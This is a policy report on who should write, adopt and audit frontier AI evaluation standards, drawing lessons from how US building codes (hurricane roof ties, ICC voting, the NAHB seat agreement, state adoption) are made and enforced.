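# Who should write frontier AI evaluation standards: lessons from how building codes are made and enforced

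## How building codes are written, adopted and enforced, and what AI evaluations are

An AI evaluation standard is an agreed rule for testing an AI model. It sets out what danger the test looks for, how testers run it, how they report the result and what result is acceptable. Somebody has to write the rule, give it legal force and check that the companies training the models comply. One body could do all three. A government agency could draft the tests, make them binding and send in its own examiners, and an industry association could do something similar through contracts with its members. Or several bodies could divide the work, as they have for American buildings for about a century.

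In the United States, private organisations write *model codes*, complete building codes with no legal force of their own. States and cities adopt them into law, often with changes, and local officials inspect the construction. Few other countries use this system. In many, a ministry or agency sets a national code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025), so the work can be concentrated in one body for buildings too. This report compares building codes with AI evaluations on three functions: *writing* (setting a standard's text), *adopting* (giving it legal force) and *auditing* (checking compliance, which builders call inspection).

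### One rule, from proposal to occupancy

Wind blowing over a house pulls the roof upward. Unless something carries that pull down through the walls to the foundation, the roof can come off, and the walls may then follow. PNNL's *Continuous Load Path Provided with Connections from the Roof through the Wall*, a guide from a federal laboratory, explains that the joints between roof, wall and foundation tend to be the weakest points, and that when one joint fails, its load shifts to others, which may fail in turn. The remedy is the hurricane tie, a small metal strap or clip that fixes each rafter or roof truss to the wall below.

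The rule requiring such ties starts with ASCE 7, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers that sets the minimum loads, including wind, that a building must withstand. The model codes in turn contain tables of uplift loads, which builders can use to choose a connector, according to the engineering magazine Structure (2022). The codes also need a threshold below which plain nails are enough. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) tested roof joints with nails driven in at an angle. According to NAHB's *Structural and Fire Performance*, the results justify crediting three large nails with 200 pounds of resistance. Since its 2012 edition, the model residential code has used that figure as the trigger for hurricane clips, and most roofs in low-wind areas fall below it. So a trade association produced evidence for the threshold at which its own members must spend more.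 Its involvement doesn't make the number wrong, and another laboratory can check it by testing the same joint, but it shows how early an interested party can enter the process.

Anyone can propose a change to the model codes that most states and cities use. The International Code Council (ICC), the non-profit that publishes these codes, selects a committee of volunteer experts to hear each proposal. The ICC's *Updates to the 2025 Proposed Changes to the International Codes* (2025) lists fifteen members on the 2025 structural committee. The chair worked for the American Wood Council, and the other members included engineers from the building departments of Denver, Seattle and San Francisco, an engineer from a truss company, and representatives of home builders and metal building manufacturers. The committee votes on each proposal after public testimony, but the ICC's government members, most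 of them building officials, cast the final vote.

This process is slow. Committees heard structural and residential proposals for the 2027 codes in Orlando in April and May 2025. The ICC released the final results in the summer of 2026, and NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) listed February 2027 as the expected publication date for the residential code. Publication alone does not require builders to follow the code.

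That obligation comes from a legislature, a state agency or a city council, usually through *incorporation by reference*, in which the law cites the private document instead of copying it out. The text then binds everyone in the jurisdiction, but the private organisation still owns the copyright, as the law professor Cary Coglianese points out in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*. Adopters can also change the text, and the roof tie shows how much their versions can differ.

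New York City's building code, in the section headed *2308.7.5 Wind uplift*, has a table of the uplift forces that roof connections must resist. For a roof spanning 28 feet, with framing every two feet, each connection must resist 212 pounds at a design wind speed of 90 miles per hour and 409 pounds at 110. On more exposed ground, the builder multiplies these figures by a further factor. The factor is 1.40 for a roof 30 feet up in the middle exposure category, which raises the 409 pounds to about 573. *Roof-Ceiling Construction* (2019), an ordinance of the village of Mahomet, Illinois, amends the corresponding section of the residential code. Its two sentences on uplift require trusses to have "connections capable of resisting uplift forces" but give no figure.

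Moore, Oklahoma, by contrast, strengthened its building code after a tornado in 2013. The tornado, the city's third violent one in 14 years, killed 24 people there, including seven pupils at an elementary school, according to the International Code Council's *The financial value of building more resiliency into residential building codes*. In March 2014 the city council approved local amendments meant to keep houses standing in winds of up to 135 miles per hour. The local radio station KGOU's *Moore Approves Tornado Resistant Building Codes* (2014) lists straps from roof to wall studs, anchors from frame to foundation and continuous plywood bracing among the new requirements. One builder put the added cost at about $1.50 a square foot.

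When a city council changes its building code, the change applies only to permits issued afterward. Some residents of Moore had hired contractors within a week of the storm, and each house had to meet the code in force on the day the city issued its permit. KGOU's *Moore's Rush To Rebuild Left Hundreds Of Homes With A Lesser Building Code* (2014) found that six months after the vote, the city had issued more than 600 permits for houses in the damaged area since the tornadoes, most of them under the old rules, and that builders were putting up only 152 homes to the stricter standard.

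The *building official*, the local officer who runs the permit system, then enforces the rule. The builder applies for a permit with a description of the work, including drawings where the department requires them, and the department approves or refuses the application. During this plan review, the department checks that the plans for a roof tie call for a connector strong enough for the span and the local wind. The official's powers come from the adopted code. The International Code Council's *2025 ICC Committee Action Agenda (CAH #1)* (2025) includes an outline of the model building code's enforcement part, with headings for permits, inspections, certificates of occupancy, appeals, violations and stop-work orders. A private organisation therefore drafts both the inspector's powers and the builder's duties, though neither has legal force until a government adopts the text.

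The site inspection has to happen before drywall and cladding hide the ties. PNNL notes that in a finished house it is difficult to tell whether a continuous path from roof to foundation exists. In Moore, KGOU's reporter followed a city official, Shane Speegle, through a newly framed house while the joints were still visible. Ties missed at this stage are expensive to add later. Home Innovation Research Labs' *Retrofit Improvements Roof to Wall Connection* estimates that adding ties to a typical 2,500-square-foot home costs $2,300 to $3,600 with professional installation, including only $350 to $800 for materials.

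The residential code's inspection chapter, as reproduced in the City of Bluefield's *Required Inspections for construction pursuant to the International Residential Code (IRC)*, allows the building official to order any further inspection and to accept reports from approved private agencies. The official still makes the decision when an agency does the inspection.

The final inspection takes place once the house is built. MyBuildingPermit.com's *Residential Building Final* (2024), a checklist for builders in Washington State, requires the approved plans to be on site and every earlier inspection to be signed off before builders request it. If the house passes, the official issues a certificate of occupancy, which is legally required before anyone moves in. The certificate records that an inspector found no violations at the time. It does not guarantee the absence of hidden defects, according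 to Jaspector's *Certificate of occupancy residential IRC 2018*, a commercial guide. Enforcement of most of the code ends with the certificate. The main exception is fire safety, for which inspections can continue through the life of the building.

### How the division came about

Insurers wrote the first American model code. A group of underwriters paying to rebuild burnt cities formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866, and the board published a recommended building code in 1905. According to *A History of U.S. Building Codes*, by the code consultant Glenn Mathewson, the board gave free copies and training to any jurisdiction that wanted to adopt the code. Many adopted it, some with changes.

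By the 1920s codes varied widely between cities, and many required builders to use specific materials and methods. Complaints about the cost reached the federal government, and in 1921 the Commerce Department set up a Building Code Committee to study the existing codes and draft recommendations. The federal government later funded research on fire, plumbing and lumber for decades, but it left states and cities the power to make codes binding.

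Building officials then began writing codes themselves. A western association published a model code in 1927, and southern and northeastern associations had done the same by the 1950s. Officials wanted structural rules as well as fire rules, and each region had its own hazards. By the 1960s there were four competing model codes, one from the insurers and three from the officials, which annoyed architects and builders who worked nationwide. The four groups published a joint code for houses in 1971. The insurers had stopped writing codes by the end of that decade, and in 1994 the officials' three associations formed the ICC. It issued a plumbing code in 1995 and its first residential code in 2000, and the older associations dissolved in 2002.

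Responsibility for writing building codes moved from insurers, who paid for fire losses, to the officials who enforced the codes. The regional codes took about seventy years to merge into a single national code. The pressure to merge came largely from the regulated industry, which found several sets of rules harder to work with than one.

### Codes, standards and guidelines

In the building field, the words "code", "standard" and "guideline" have narrower meanings than in everyday use. A *code*, such as the International Residential Code, is a broad set of requirements in mandatory language, ready for a government to enact. A *standard* sets technical criteria for a narrower subject, as ASCE 7 does for loads, and usually becomes law only when a code cites it. *Understanding Building Codes*, from NIST, the federal standards institute that investigates building failures, describes standards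 as the principal building blocks of model codes. A *guideline* offers advice and normally avoids mandatory wording, though Coglianese quotes one on managing risks in buildings, from the society of heating and cooling engineers, which states that emergency crews "must be able to access the building".

The distinction between prescriptive and performance standards matters more for AI. A *prescriptive* standard states what the builder must do. The Congressional Research Service's example is a maximum spacing between studs in a two-storey house. A *performance* standard states the required result and leaves the method open. Mathewson's example is a wall that must resist fire for a set period, whatever its materials. Both approaches are used for roof ties. In areas of moderate wind a builder can follow prescribed fastenings, while in hurricane-prone regions PNNL's guide calls for a licensed engineer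 to design the connections.

Prescriptive rules are easy to audit because an inspector can check them directly, for example by counting nails. Performance rules leave room for new methods but need an auditor who can judge a calculation or a test report. They also need a benchmark. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) notes that codes usually judge a performance design against the results expected from following the prescriptive rules. It also describes a newer type of rule, the outcome-based requirement, under which someone measures the building's performance after people have moved in.

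### What an AI evaluation is

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains one. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations are exams with an answer key. The evaluations that raise the question of public standards test for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

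A test for that ability can resemble a drug trial. Researchers recruit people with no laboratory training and randomly assign them to two groups. Everyone gets the same task, a harmless stand-in for one step of the dangerous work, with the same time limit and internet access. One group also gets the model. Experts then score the results without knowing which participants had the model, and the difference between the groups' scores is the *uplift* the model provides.

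How strongly a doubled success rate suggests that a model helps people depends on how many people were tested. Suppose 3 of 20 people succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. If the model made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still split them at least that unevenly about 45% of the time. If the results were 30 of 200 and 60 of 200, the same doubling would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. A standard that required "an uplift test" without specifying the number of participants would let a developer run one too small to detect a real effect.

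*Elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out the ability, matters at least as much. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the refusing version measures the safeguard and the ability together. Someone who has stolen a copy of the model, or found a way around the refusals, can use the ability without the safeguard. Testers can also give the model search tools, let it try many times, or have a skilled user write its instructions, each of which may raise the score. If testers made little effort at elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

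An evaluation standard therefore has to settle at least six things, and the roof tie has a rough counterpart for each.

| What the standard must fix | Roof tie | Novice biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Uplift at the local design wind speed | Help to an untrained person with a specified dangerous step |
| Effort to draw out the ability | How the laboratory loads the joint | Refusals on or off, tools, hours, number of attempts, skill of the testers |
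| Scoring | Pounds of force the joint resists | Success rate against the group without the model, with a margin of error |
| Threshold | 200 pounds for three nails; beyond that, clips | The uplift at which the developer must act |
| Reporting | Approved plans and signed inspection record | What the regulator sees, what the public sees, and what stays secret because it would help an attacker |
| Consequence | Stop-work order, or no certificate of occupancy | Stronger safeguards, a delayed release or no release |

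The standard could prescribe the task, the tools and the group sizes, or it could require the developer to show by any sound method that uplift stays below a limit. A prescriptive test is easier to check and to compare across companies, but it may go out of date with the next model.

Different authors can fill in different parts of the right-hand column. The work is already split this way for roof ties. Engineers set the wind load, the ICC's voters decide what goes into the model code, a city council can require more, and the building official withholds the certificate. Biologists and testing specialists might be the right people to design the task and the scoring, but their expertise does not determine how much uplift the public should tolerate or what happens to a company whose model exceeds that limit.

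## Who decides the text of a code: procedures and voting records

Government officials cast the final vote on most ICC codes, and the ICC cites this when critics accuse it of favouring industry. Officials lost their final vote on the energy code in 2021. Even on the other codes, a committee has usually determined how large a majority officials need before they vote, and they never vote separately on most proposals. A body writing AI evaluation standards would have to make the same consequential choices about committee seats, majorities and the publication of votes.

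### From proposal to final vote

The ICC's *CP#28-05* (2019), a policy usually called CP 28, requires anyone who proposes a change to supply the exact wording, their reasons, technical evidence and a statement of whether the change would raise construction costs. ICC staff check that the paperwork is complete, but the ICC does not vouch for the evidence.

The ICC's board appoints the committee that hears the proposal, and at least a third of the members must be regulators. Anyone may testify for two minutes, plus one minute for rebuttal, according to the ICC's *Ask Me Anything* (2025). The committee then approves, modifies or rejects the proposal by simple majority and gives a reason. The chair votes only to break a tie, and members cannot vote on proposals they submitted. Under the 2019 policy, members with a financial interest must withdraw only if they have not disclosed it, so a member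 who has disclosed one may still vote. The ICC's *The Code Development Process*, a page for the public, describes a stricter rule that bars members from voting whenever they have a conflict of interest.

Anyone who objects to the committee's decision can file a public comment. The comment sends the proposal to another hearing, where the ICC's government members vote. Voters must be public officials or employees whose work involves making, administering or enforcing rules on public health, safety or welfare. Most people who qualify can't spend a week at a hearing in another state, so the ICC also holds an online vote a few weeks later and adds the two tallies.

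Officials can put a proposal in the code by a simple majority if the committee approved it, but they need two-thirds if the committee rejected it. A proposal with support from 60% of the officials who vote would therefore pass only if the committee had approved it. The committee's decision matters most for proposals that between half and two-thirds of voting officials support.

Friesen, an engineer who has served on the ICC's plumbing panel, argues in *Everyone has a voice in building code changes* (2022) that officials should make the final decision because they have no financial stake in the outcome and know what it takes to enforce a rule. His argument applies best to contested proposals. If nobody files a comment on a proposal, officials approve the committee's decision on it without testimony, in a single vote that covers a long list of proposals. The ICC received more than 2,300 proposed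 changes for the 2027 codes, according to its *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026). The ICC's *Final Public Comment Hearing Results on the 2026 Proposed Changes* (2026) lists about 260 items for individual consideration, and fewer than 150 of them reached the online ballot.

The ICC also uses a different procedure, the *consensus committee*, for documents it classes as standards. Interest groups share the seats, and the committee's vote settles the text, with no later vote by a wider group of officials. According to Colker, an ICC vice president, members decide how to handle individual suggestions by simple majority, but approving the finished standard takes two-thirds. Members who vote no or abstain must give a reason. The committee can publish successive drafts for public comment, though on later drafts the public may comment only on what has changed.

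If officials hold exactly a third of the seats, the other members can approve a text over the objection of every official, but only if all the other members vote for it. If even one of them doesn't, the officials can block the text, though they can never pass one alone. SAFA, the AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, will also have to decide whether its committee's vote is final.

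### Four seats out of eleven

In October 2019, the New York Times article *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* disclosed a written agreement between the ICC and the National Association of Home Builders. The agreement guaranteed the builders four of the 11 voting seats on each of two committees.

Sources differ on when the agreement was made. HuffPost's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights* (2021) dates it to 2011. Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes* gives a fuller chronology, drawn partly from a summary that both parties had approved. The parties signed the agreement in 2002 and amended it in 2005. It came to cover the energy code in 2011, when the ICC reorganised its committees.

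Under the agreement, NAHB would nominate a third of the voting members of the residential code committee and, in return, publicly support adoption of the code at every level of government. The 2005 amendment sent all proposed changes to the residential code to that committee and named NAHB a "strategic partner". Ron Jones, a former NAHB board member, told the Times that the builders had taken the ICC "hostage" by threatening to promote other codes. Whether or not that is fair, both sides had reason to make the deal. A model code is worth little to its publisher unless governments adopt it, and a builders' association with members in every state can help or hinder adoption.

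Accounts differ on how secret the agreement was. Timothy Ballo, a lawyer at the environmental law firm Earthjustice, had heard rumours of it and filed open-records requests with ICC board members who worked for states and cities. The ICC eventually let him read the document and write the summary. Michael Pfeiffer, an ICC vice president, told Fine Homebuilding that the agreement was common knowledge among people who worked on codes, but acknowledged that the ICC had never published it. Even after the Times article, the ICC would not release the full text.

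The committee had 12 members, but the chair voted only to break ties, so a proposal normally needed six of 11 votes to pass. The builders' four nominees could defeat a proposal if two of the other seven members voted with them.

A rough calculation shows how much four seats can matter. Suppose four members are certain to oppose a proposal and each of the other seven has a 70% chance of supporting it, independently of the rest. The proposal would pass about 33% of the time. If all eleven members had that 70% chance, it would pass about 92% of the time. A rejection delays the proposal and also raises the share of officials needed to approve it later from half to two-thirds.

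All of this assumes that the four vote together. Greg Ugalde, then NAHB's chairman, denied this, saying the nominees made up their own minds. Only the members' individual votes could settle the point. Ugalde also argued that the industry that has to build to the code should have a voice in writing it. That is reasonable, because builders know what a requirement costs on site and may notice before an official does that a rule is impossible to follow.

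The ICC's *The code development process is open, balanced and inclusive*, its reply to the Times, adds that the ICC also reserves seats for architects, structural engineers and the fire service. It says that the builders' nominees go through the same application and review as everyone else, and that industry representatives are never a majority on any committee. The last point is true but does not answer the criticism, because a minority of four with two allies can block.

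### Did the agreement stall the energy code?

The energy code is a good place to look for an effect because analysts estimate how much energy each edition would save. The estimated savings were large before 2011 and almost disappeared in the next two editions.

| Edition | Reported gain for homes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 11% more efficient than the 2006 edition | HuffPost |
| 2012 | 37% more efficient than the 2006 edition | HuffPost |
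| 2015 | Less than 1% over the previous edition | Fine Homebuilding |
| 2018 | Less than 2% over the previous edition | Fine Homebuilding |
| 2021 | 8% to 14% over the previous edition | HuffPost |

The timing fits the critics' account, and so do NAHB's own statements. In a 2015 newsletter quoted by Fine Homebuilding, NAHB told members that it had taken a position on 259 proposals and that the committees had agreed with it on 81% of them. Only 6% of the proposals it opposed got through the committee hearings intact. NAHB also took credit for keeping out requirements for high-efficiency water heating, solar-ready new homes, and windows that would have needed triple glazing in cold regions. A trade association has some reason to exaggerate its successes to its members, but these claims are hard to reconcile with NAHB's position that the seats made no difference.

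Another possible explanation is that the 2009 and 2012 editions used up the cheap savings, leaving only measures that cost more than they were worth. The 2021 figures are evidence against a strong version of this idea, since savings that had run out could not have returned six years later. But they don't show that the 2021 measures were worth their price. Anne Anderson, a longtime NAHB member, told HuffPost that insulation might add $1,000 to the cost of a house in Georgia or Florida and save $42 a year. She said it would take 100 years to pay off. By her own figures it would take about 24 years, ignoring interest, and a buyer might still reasonably decline it.

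Another explanation is that few officials voted. According to IIBEC's *Online Governmental Consensus Vote Sees Significant Increase in Participation* (2017), the 2016 online vote drew more than 162,000 votes on 577 proposals, an average of about 280 each. Individual proposals drew between 158 and 780 votes, even after a marked increase in turnout. City staff who wanted stricter energy rules often did not know they could vote. John Phelan, an energy manager for Fort Collins, Colorado, said that nobody was using the process until 2018 or 2019.

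The officials who voted may have shared the builders' view. NAHB (2026) maintains that state and local code officials usually agree with home builders that a change must not price buyers out. If the officials voting in 2013 and 2016 agreed, the energy code might have stalled even without reserved seats.

The 2021 edition comes closest to a test of the seats' effect. The agreement was still in force when the Times described it, a few weeks before officials voted on that edition. The committee had rejected many of the energy proposals, but officials passed them anyway, so the seats could not hold back the code once enough officials voted. The seats probably did contribute to the earlier stall, because they made rejection in committee more likely at a time when few supporters of efficiency were voting and a two-thirds majority was hard to assemble. With so few editions to compare, nobody can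 say how much of the stall they caused.

### The 2019 vote and the end of voting on energy

Kim Havey, the sustainability director of Minneapolis, wanted stricter standards for large buildings, but his state controlled those rules and used the ICC's energy code. He learned that his job qualified him to vote on the code's next edition. The Energy Efficient Codes Coalition, an advocacy group, and the US Conference of Mayors were telling officials across the country that they could vote too, including staff in health, housing and sustainability departments who had never taken part. Hundreds applied. HuffPost reported that the votes ran three to one in favour of stricter efficiency rules and of wiring new buildings for electric appliances and car chargers.

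Twenty of the energy proposals that passed the online vote had failed at both the committee hearing and the public comment hearing. *2021 Energy Code Progress Challenged*, a defence of the vote by New Buildings Institute, which promotes efficient buildings, quotes the ICC staff's review. The staff found that no earlier proposal had passed online after two rejections since online voting began in 2014. They also found that CP 28 allowed this, that each of the 20 proposals had received the required two-thirds of the vote, and that no voting irregularities had occurred. The ICC's board unanimously certified the results in March 2020.

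NAHB (2020) conceded that the ICC had followed its procedures but said that others had "exploited" them. It questioned the eligibility of many voters and asked the ICC to reconsider proposals that had lost twice. Its objection has some merit. People at the hearings had listened to the arguments and rejected the proposals, but online voters could approve them without hearing any testimony. Anderson described one case in which the proponent of a battery storage proposal found an error in it and asked people to vote against it, but the online voters approved it anyway.

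On the other hand, very few officials had voted at the hearings. New Buildings Institute reports that between three and 64 people voted on each proposal in Las Vegas, while more than 2,000 who had not attended voted online. Sending one official to the hearing could cost a city $2,200 and take seven working days, so it is not obvious that the people who attended represented what cities want better than the online voters did.

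The builders and the American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, appealed 25 of the measures. A three-member appeals board that included Anderson overturned five, including the wiring for car chargers. The board found no evidence that anyone had voted improperly, but it still recommended that the ICC end the officials' vote on energy by turning the energy code into a standard under a consensus committee. No appellant had asked for this, and NAHB denied having asked the board members for it. When the recommendation reached the ICC's long-term planning committee, Craig Drumheller of NAHB moved to endorse it, and the motion passed eight to six.

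Before 2019, NAHB wanted more officials to vote. HuffPost found a 2016 blog post in which the chair of NAHB's codes committee called low turnout "a real problem", and in 2018 Drumheller praised the association's voting guides. By January 2021, NAHB's chairman was warning that the online vote allowed "political manipulation of the outcome". Many organisations come to dislike a procedure after losing under it, and efficiency advocates might have done the same had they lost.

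A committee appointed by the ICC's board now has the final say over the energy code, with a third of its seats for government. Officials can still vote on other codes, such as those for plumbing and swimming pools. Three-quarters of the written comments opposed the change, and the US Department of Energy wrote that the need for it "remains unclear". According to Energy News Network, the board, made up of 18 government officials from around the country, approved it in March 2021 in a meeting that it did not stream to the public. The ICC said that the new procedure would allow more scientific and economic deliberation and win wider support for the result.

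CP 28 appeared to forbid this. It calls the final vote of government members a core principle of the ICC, which the board may not change unless two-thirds of the government and honorary members who respond agree. The ICC's *CP#28-05* (2021), revised four months after the board's decision, still contained the principle word for word. The board had moved the energy code outside the policy by reclassifying it as a standard, without amending the principle. An AI standards body could bypass a similar guarantee of public control in its founding document the same way, unless that document also restricted who may reclassify a text.

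By their own account, the builders have done well under the new procedure. Pro Builder's *NAHB Achieves Major Policy Victories in 2025* reports that NAHB's members on the committee for the 2027 energy code kept the flexibility and cost savings they had won in the previous edition.

### The vote of May 2026

The officials kept their vote on the remaining codes, but the ICC changed how a proposal reaches that vote. The ICC's *LTCDP Final Report* records that the board approved a second committee hearing, at which the same committee reconsiders each proposal that has drawn comments. Another new rule keeps a proposal off the online ballot if it has failed at both committee hearings and at the public comment hearing. NAHB supported this "three strikes rule" as a response to what happened in 2019.

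The rule gives the officials who attend the public comment hearing considerable power. A proposal that the committee has rejected goes to the online vote only if it wins two-thirds of the votes at that hearing. At the best-attended vote of the 2019 hearings, 64 people took part, so under this rule 22 of them could have kept a rejected proposal from an electorate of thousands. If the rule had applied that year, and a second committee hearing had gone the same way as the first, none of the 20 energy proposals would have reached the online ballot. In 2026 the rule stopped more than 70 proposals. NAHB welcomed the defeat of proposals including stricter wildfire rules modelled on California's.

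The rule also saves time and keeps the ballot from getting very long. Beth Tubbs, the ICC's vice president for codes, said in 2025 that the second committee hearing had resolved many concerns, leaving many proposals with no further comments. That would explain part of the drop from 577 proposals on the 2016 ballot to fewer than 150 ten years later.

The online vote ran from 8 to 22 May. NAHB's *2026 ICC Online Governmental Consensus Voting Resource* (2026), a guide for officials, recommended rejecting 12 items and approving 10, with a short reason for each. NAHB's *Code Development* encourages members to maintain good relations with their local code officials and make sure those officials can vote. The sprinkler industry's association, NFSA (2026), also published recommendations, emphasizing fire safety. Washington State's building officials had a guide too, but WABO (2026) urged members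 to read the proposals for themselves and "vote your conscience".

Industry does not vote or lobby as one bloc either. *2027 I-Code Development Continues*, from the wood industry group AWC, celebrates the defeat of a proposal by concrete and masonry interests that would have restricted exposed timber. This competition gives officials some protection, since each side has a reason to look for flaws in the other's evidence. It helps less when a rule would raise costs for every builder and the people it would benefit have no trade association.

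The ICC now requires voters to acknowledge that it endorses no voting guide and that they need not follow one. They must also affirm that they have done enough work to cast an informed vote, or that their government has told them how to vote.

NAHB reported that it got the outcome it wanted on 85% of the proposals affecting residential construction. Officials at the April hearing had approved a requirement for professionally prepared fire protection plans in areas at risk of wildfire. NAHB's guide recommended rejecting it, and it failed in the final count. The guide also opposed extending flood-resistant construction requirements to land with a 1-in-500 chance of flooding each year. NAHB put the cost of raising a house by one foot at $4,800 to $12,200, about three times what the proponents had claimed. That proposal passed, even though its residential part needed two-thirds of the votes.

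### Do the voters know what a rule costs?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to having officials vote on the code, whichever side wins. It notes that nearly 2,300 officials cast close to 370,000 votes in the 2019 cycle, or about 160 each. Few people could study 160 technical proposals while doing another job, and a voter who knows that one vote rarely matters has little reason to try. Many of the voters have no training in engineering or architecture. Cato adds that building inspectors are in no position to weigh a safer staircase against the number of homes a city needs.

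Its examples of poor cost estimates are persuasive. A proposal to seal the gaps around pipes in parking garage floors gave a cost of $35 to $50 a gap but no total for a garage. A proposal for video communication in lifts, so that deaf passengers could call for help, was submitted for two ICC codes. One submission listed no added cost, and the other listed up to $5,000 a lift. Proposers rarely estimate benefits in money, and the ICC does not ask them to.

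Extra costs can also reduce safety. If new requirements make some new homes too expensive to build, more people stay in older buildings, which are usually less safe. An analysis of the new building alone will not include this effect.

Cato recommends waiting at least six years between editions, having ICC staff analyse costs and benefits, and replacing the officials' vote on every code with a decision by a small committee of informed stakeholders. The case for analysts is stronger than the case for abolishing the vote. A committee recommended approval of the garage proposal even after witnesses had pointed out that garages already have large openings between floors. Its members had time to deliberate, and some had relevant expertise, but they had no better estimate of the benefits than the officials would have had. Replacing the officials with a committee would not supply that estimate, and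 it may also increase the influence of groups that can afford to send people to meetings for years.

The ICC has accepted part of the criticism. Its *Procedural changes to the code development process* reports that the board agreed to revise the rules on cost statements and asked staff to develop a method.

The same difficulty would be worse for AI evaluation standards. A builder can price a metal strap, but estimating how much a biology test reduces the chance of a catastrophe is much harder, and developers would hold much of the data on what the test costs them.

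### What voting records can show about influence

NAHB's 85% success rate measures how often outcomes matched its positions, not how much it influenced them. If a lobby took positions on 100 proposals and won only the 85 on which officials would have sided with it anyway, it would have the same success rate but no influence. Another lobby might lose 60 contests out of 100 but change the result on the one rule that would have cost its members the most. The success rate also depends on which proposals a group chooses to count.

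To measure the influence of lobbying, a researcher would need to know how the same officials would have voted without it. The ICC publishes the committee's decisions and reasons, and the vote totals from the hearing and online. It keeps each official's votes for auditing, but CP 28 forbids their release. So nobody outside the ICC can check whether officials who received a builders' guide voted differently from those who did not, or whether the fire protection plan failed because of the guide or because online voters disliked it for their own reasons.

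The 2019 vote totals show that officials who voted online wanted different energy rules from the people at the hearings. Totals also show when a threshold decided the outcome, as when a proposal with 60% support fails under a two-thirds rule. But they omit proposals that people never submitted because they expected to lose in committee, and reserved seats may have had much of their effect by discouraging such proposals.

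The seating agreement was the most informative document in this history, and it became public largely because some ICC board members worked for governments with open-records laws. Those laws would not apply to company employees on the board of a private AI standards body, so outsiders could study influence there only if the body's own rules required it to publish seating agreements and individual votes.

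## How states and cities adopt codes they did not write

Each state decides whether to adopt a model code, who may change it and how soon a new edition replaces the old one. The International Code Council's *Code Adoption Process by State* (2019) describes three main routes to adoption.

In some states, one code covers every building and cities may not amend it. New Jersey's Department of Community Affairs, for example, adopts such a code by regulation. Other states set a minimum and let cities require more. A California city can do this if it finds that the local climate, geology or topography calls for a different rule. Under the law reproduced in the California Department of General Services' *AB 130 Sections* (2026), the change does not take effect until the city files that finding with the state's Building Standards Commission. In Arizona, Missouri and several other states, cities and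 counties choose their own codes, and some have none.

Many states don't fit these categories well. Texas sets a minimum but lets cities go below it. Florida allows stricter local amendments, but its state commission almost never approves one. Georgia adopts a statewide code but lets each locality decide whether to enforce it. Maine requires enforcement only in communities of more than 4,000 people. A "statewide code" may therefore leave some houses with no enforced code.

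The body that adopts building codes varies by state. In Alaska, state officials adopt them by administrative rule. In New York, a 17-member council of construction interests and government representatives adopts them. In New Hampshire, the legislature has had to approve each code by an act since 2015. Anyone who lost a dispute at the International Code Council can try again with these bodies. The National Association of Home Builders plans to give its members a toolkit for the 2027 codes, with cost analyses and recommended amendments to use when states and cities consider adopting them.

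### Why the law names an edition

Most adopting laws cite a code by its year, so a new edition has no legal force until the state or city adopts it. A law that adopted "the latest edition" would keep the rules current, but it would also let the ICC's voters change a state's law without anyone in that state voting on the change. State constitutions give lawmaking power to an elected legislature, and courts have often refused to let a legislature hand that power to a private body.

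In an early case, *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the legislature's requirement that electrical wiring follow the National Electrical Code, a private text. The court said that if lawmakers wanted a rule from the code, they should copy it into a bill, pass it and give the governor a chance to veto it. Few courts would go so far today, and citing a fixed edition is routine. Congress has told federal agencies to use private consensus standards wherever possible, according to the Congressional Research Service, but a federal regulation that incorporates a publication covers only the approved edition, not later revisions.

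Some legislatures instead set a deadline for a state agency to adopt each new code, which the agency can still amend. Connecticut allows 18 months from publication, according to the International Code Council (ICC). Maryland allows the state 18 months and its localities another 12. These periods begin after the ICC has finished its own process of writing the code. The next residential code is due in February 2027, so a rule that ICC committees first heard in the spring of 2025 could take until August 2029 to reach every builder in Maryland. If an AI evaluation standard took four years to get from its first hearing into force, developers would release several generations of models before it applied.

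Illinois comes closer to automatic adoption. State law leaves most codes to municipalities but requires the state to adopt the current version of the ICC's energy code, and cities may not amend the residential part. So when the ICC's board took the final vote on that code away from officials in 2021, it changed who writes the rules Illinois has committed to adopting, without needing anyone in Illinois to agree.

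How much this matters depends on what the text covers. A legislature might sensibly let engineers update the method for testing a bolt but still want to vote on whether new houses need wiring for car chargers. An AI law could likewise cite the latest edition of a testing method but itself set the level of danger at which a developer must act.

### How old the codes in force are

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tracks code adoption in about 22,000 jurisdictions. It counts a jurisdiction as current if it uses one of the two latest editions of both the building code and the residential code and has not weakened the provisions for the hazards it faces. FEMA's *Building Code Adoption Tracking* reports that 35% of hazard-prone jurisdictions, with 55% of the population, were current in the first quarter of fiscal 2025. By the third quarter, those figures had fallen to 21% and 38%,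 according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released* (2025).

Most of the fall in the count probably comes from a change in which editions qualify. The earlier count accepted 2018 editions, while FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025) accepts only those of 2021 and 2024. It is unlikely that hundreds of towns repealed their codes in six months, and FEMA cautions that a community built to the 2015 codes is not suddenly underprepared.

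Something similar could soon happen on a larger scale. An ICC chart from April 2026, republished as MiTek's *Master I Code Adoption Chart* (2026), lists the edition each state uses. For the building code, which covers all buildings except small houses, the states are split as follows.

| Edition in force statewide, April 2026 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2021 | 26 |
| 2018 | 6 |
| 2015 | 1 (Kentucky) |
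| 2012 | 2 (Indiana and Texas) |
| None | 7 |

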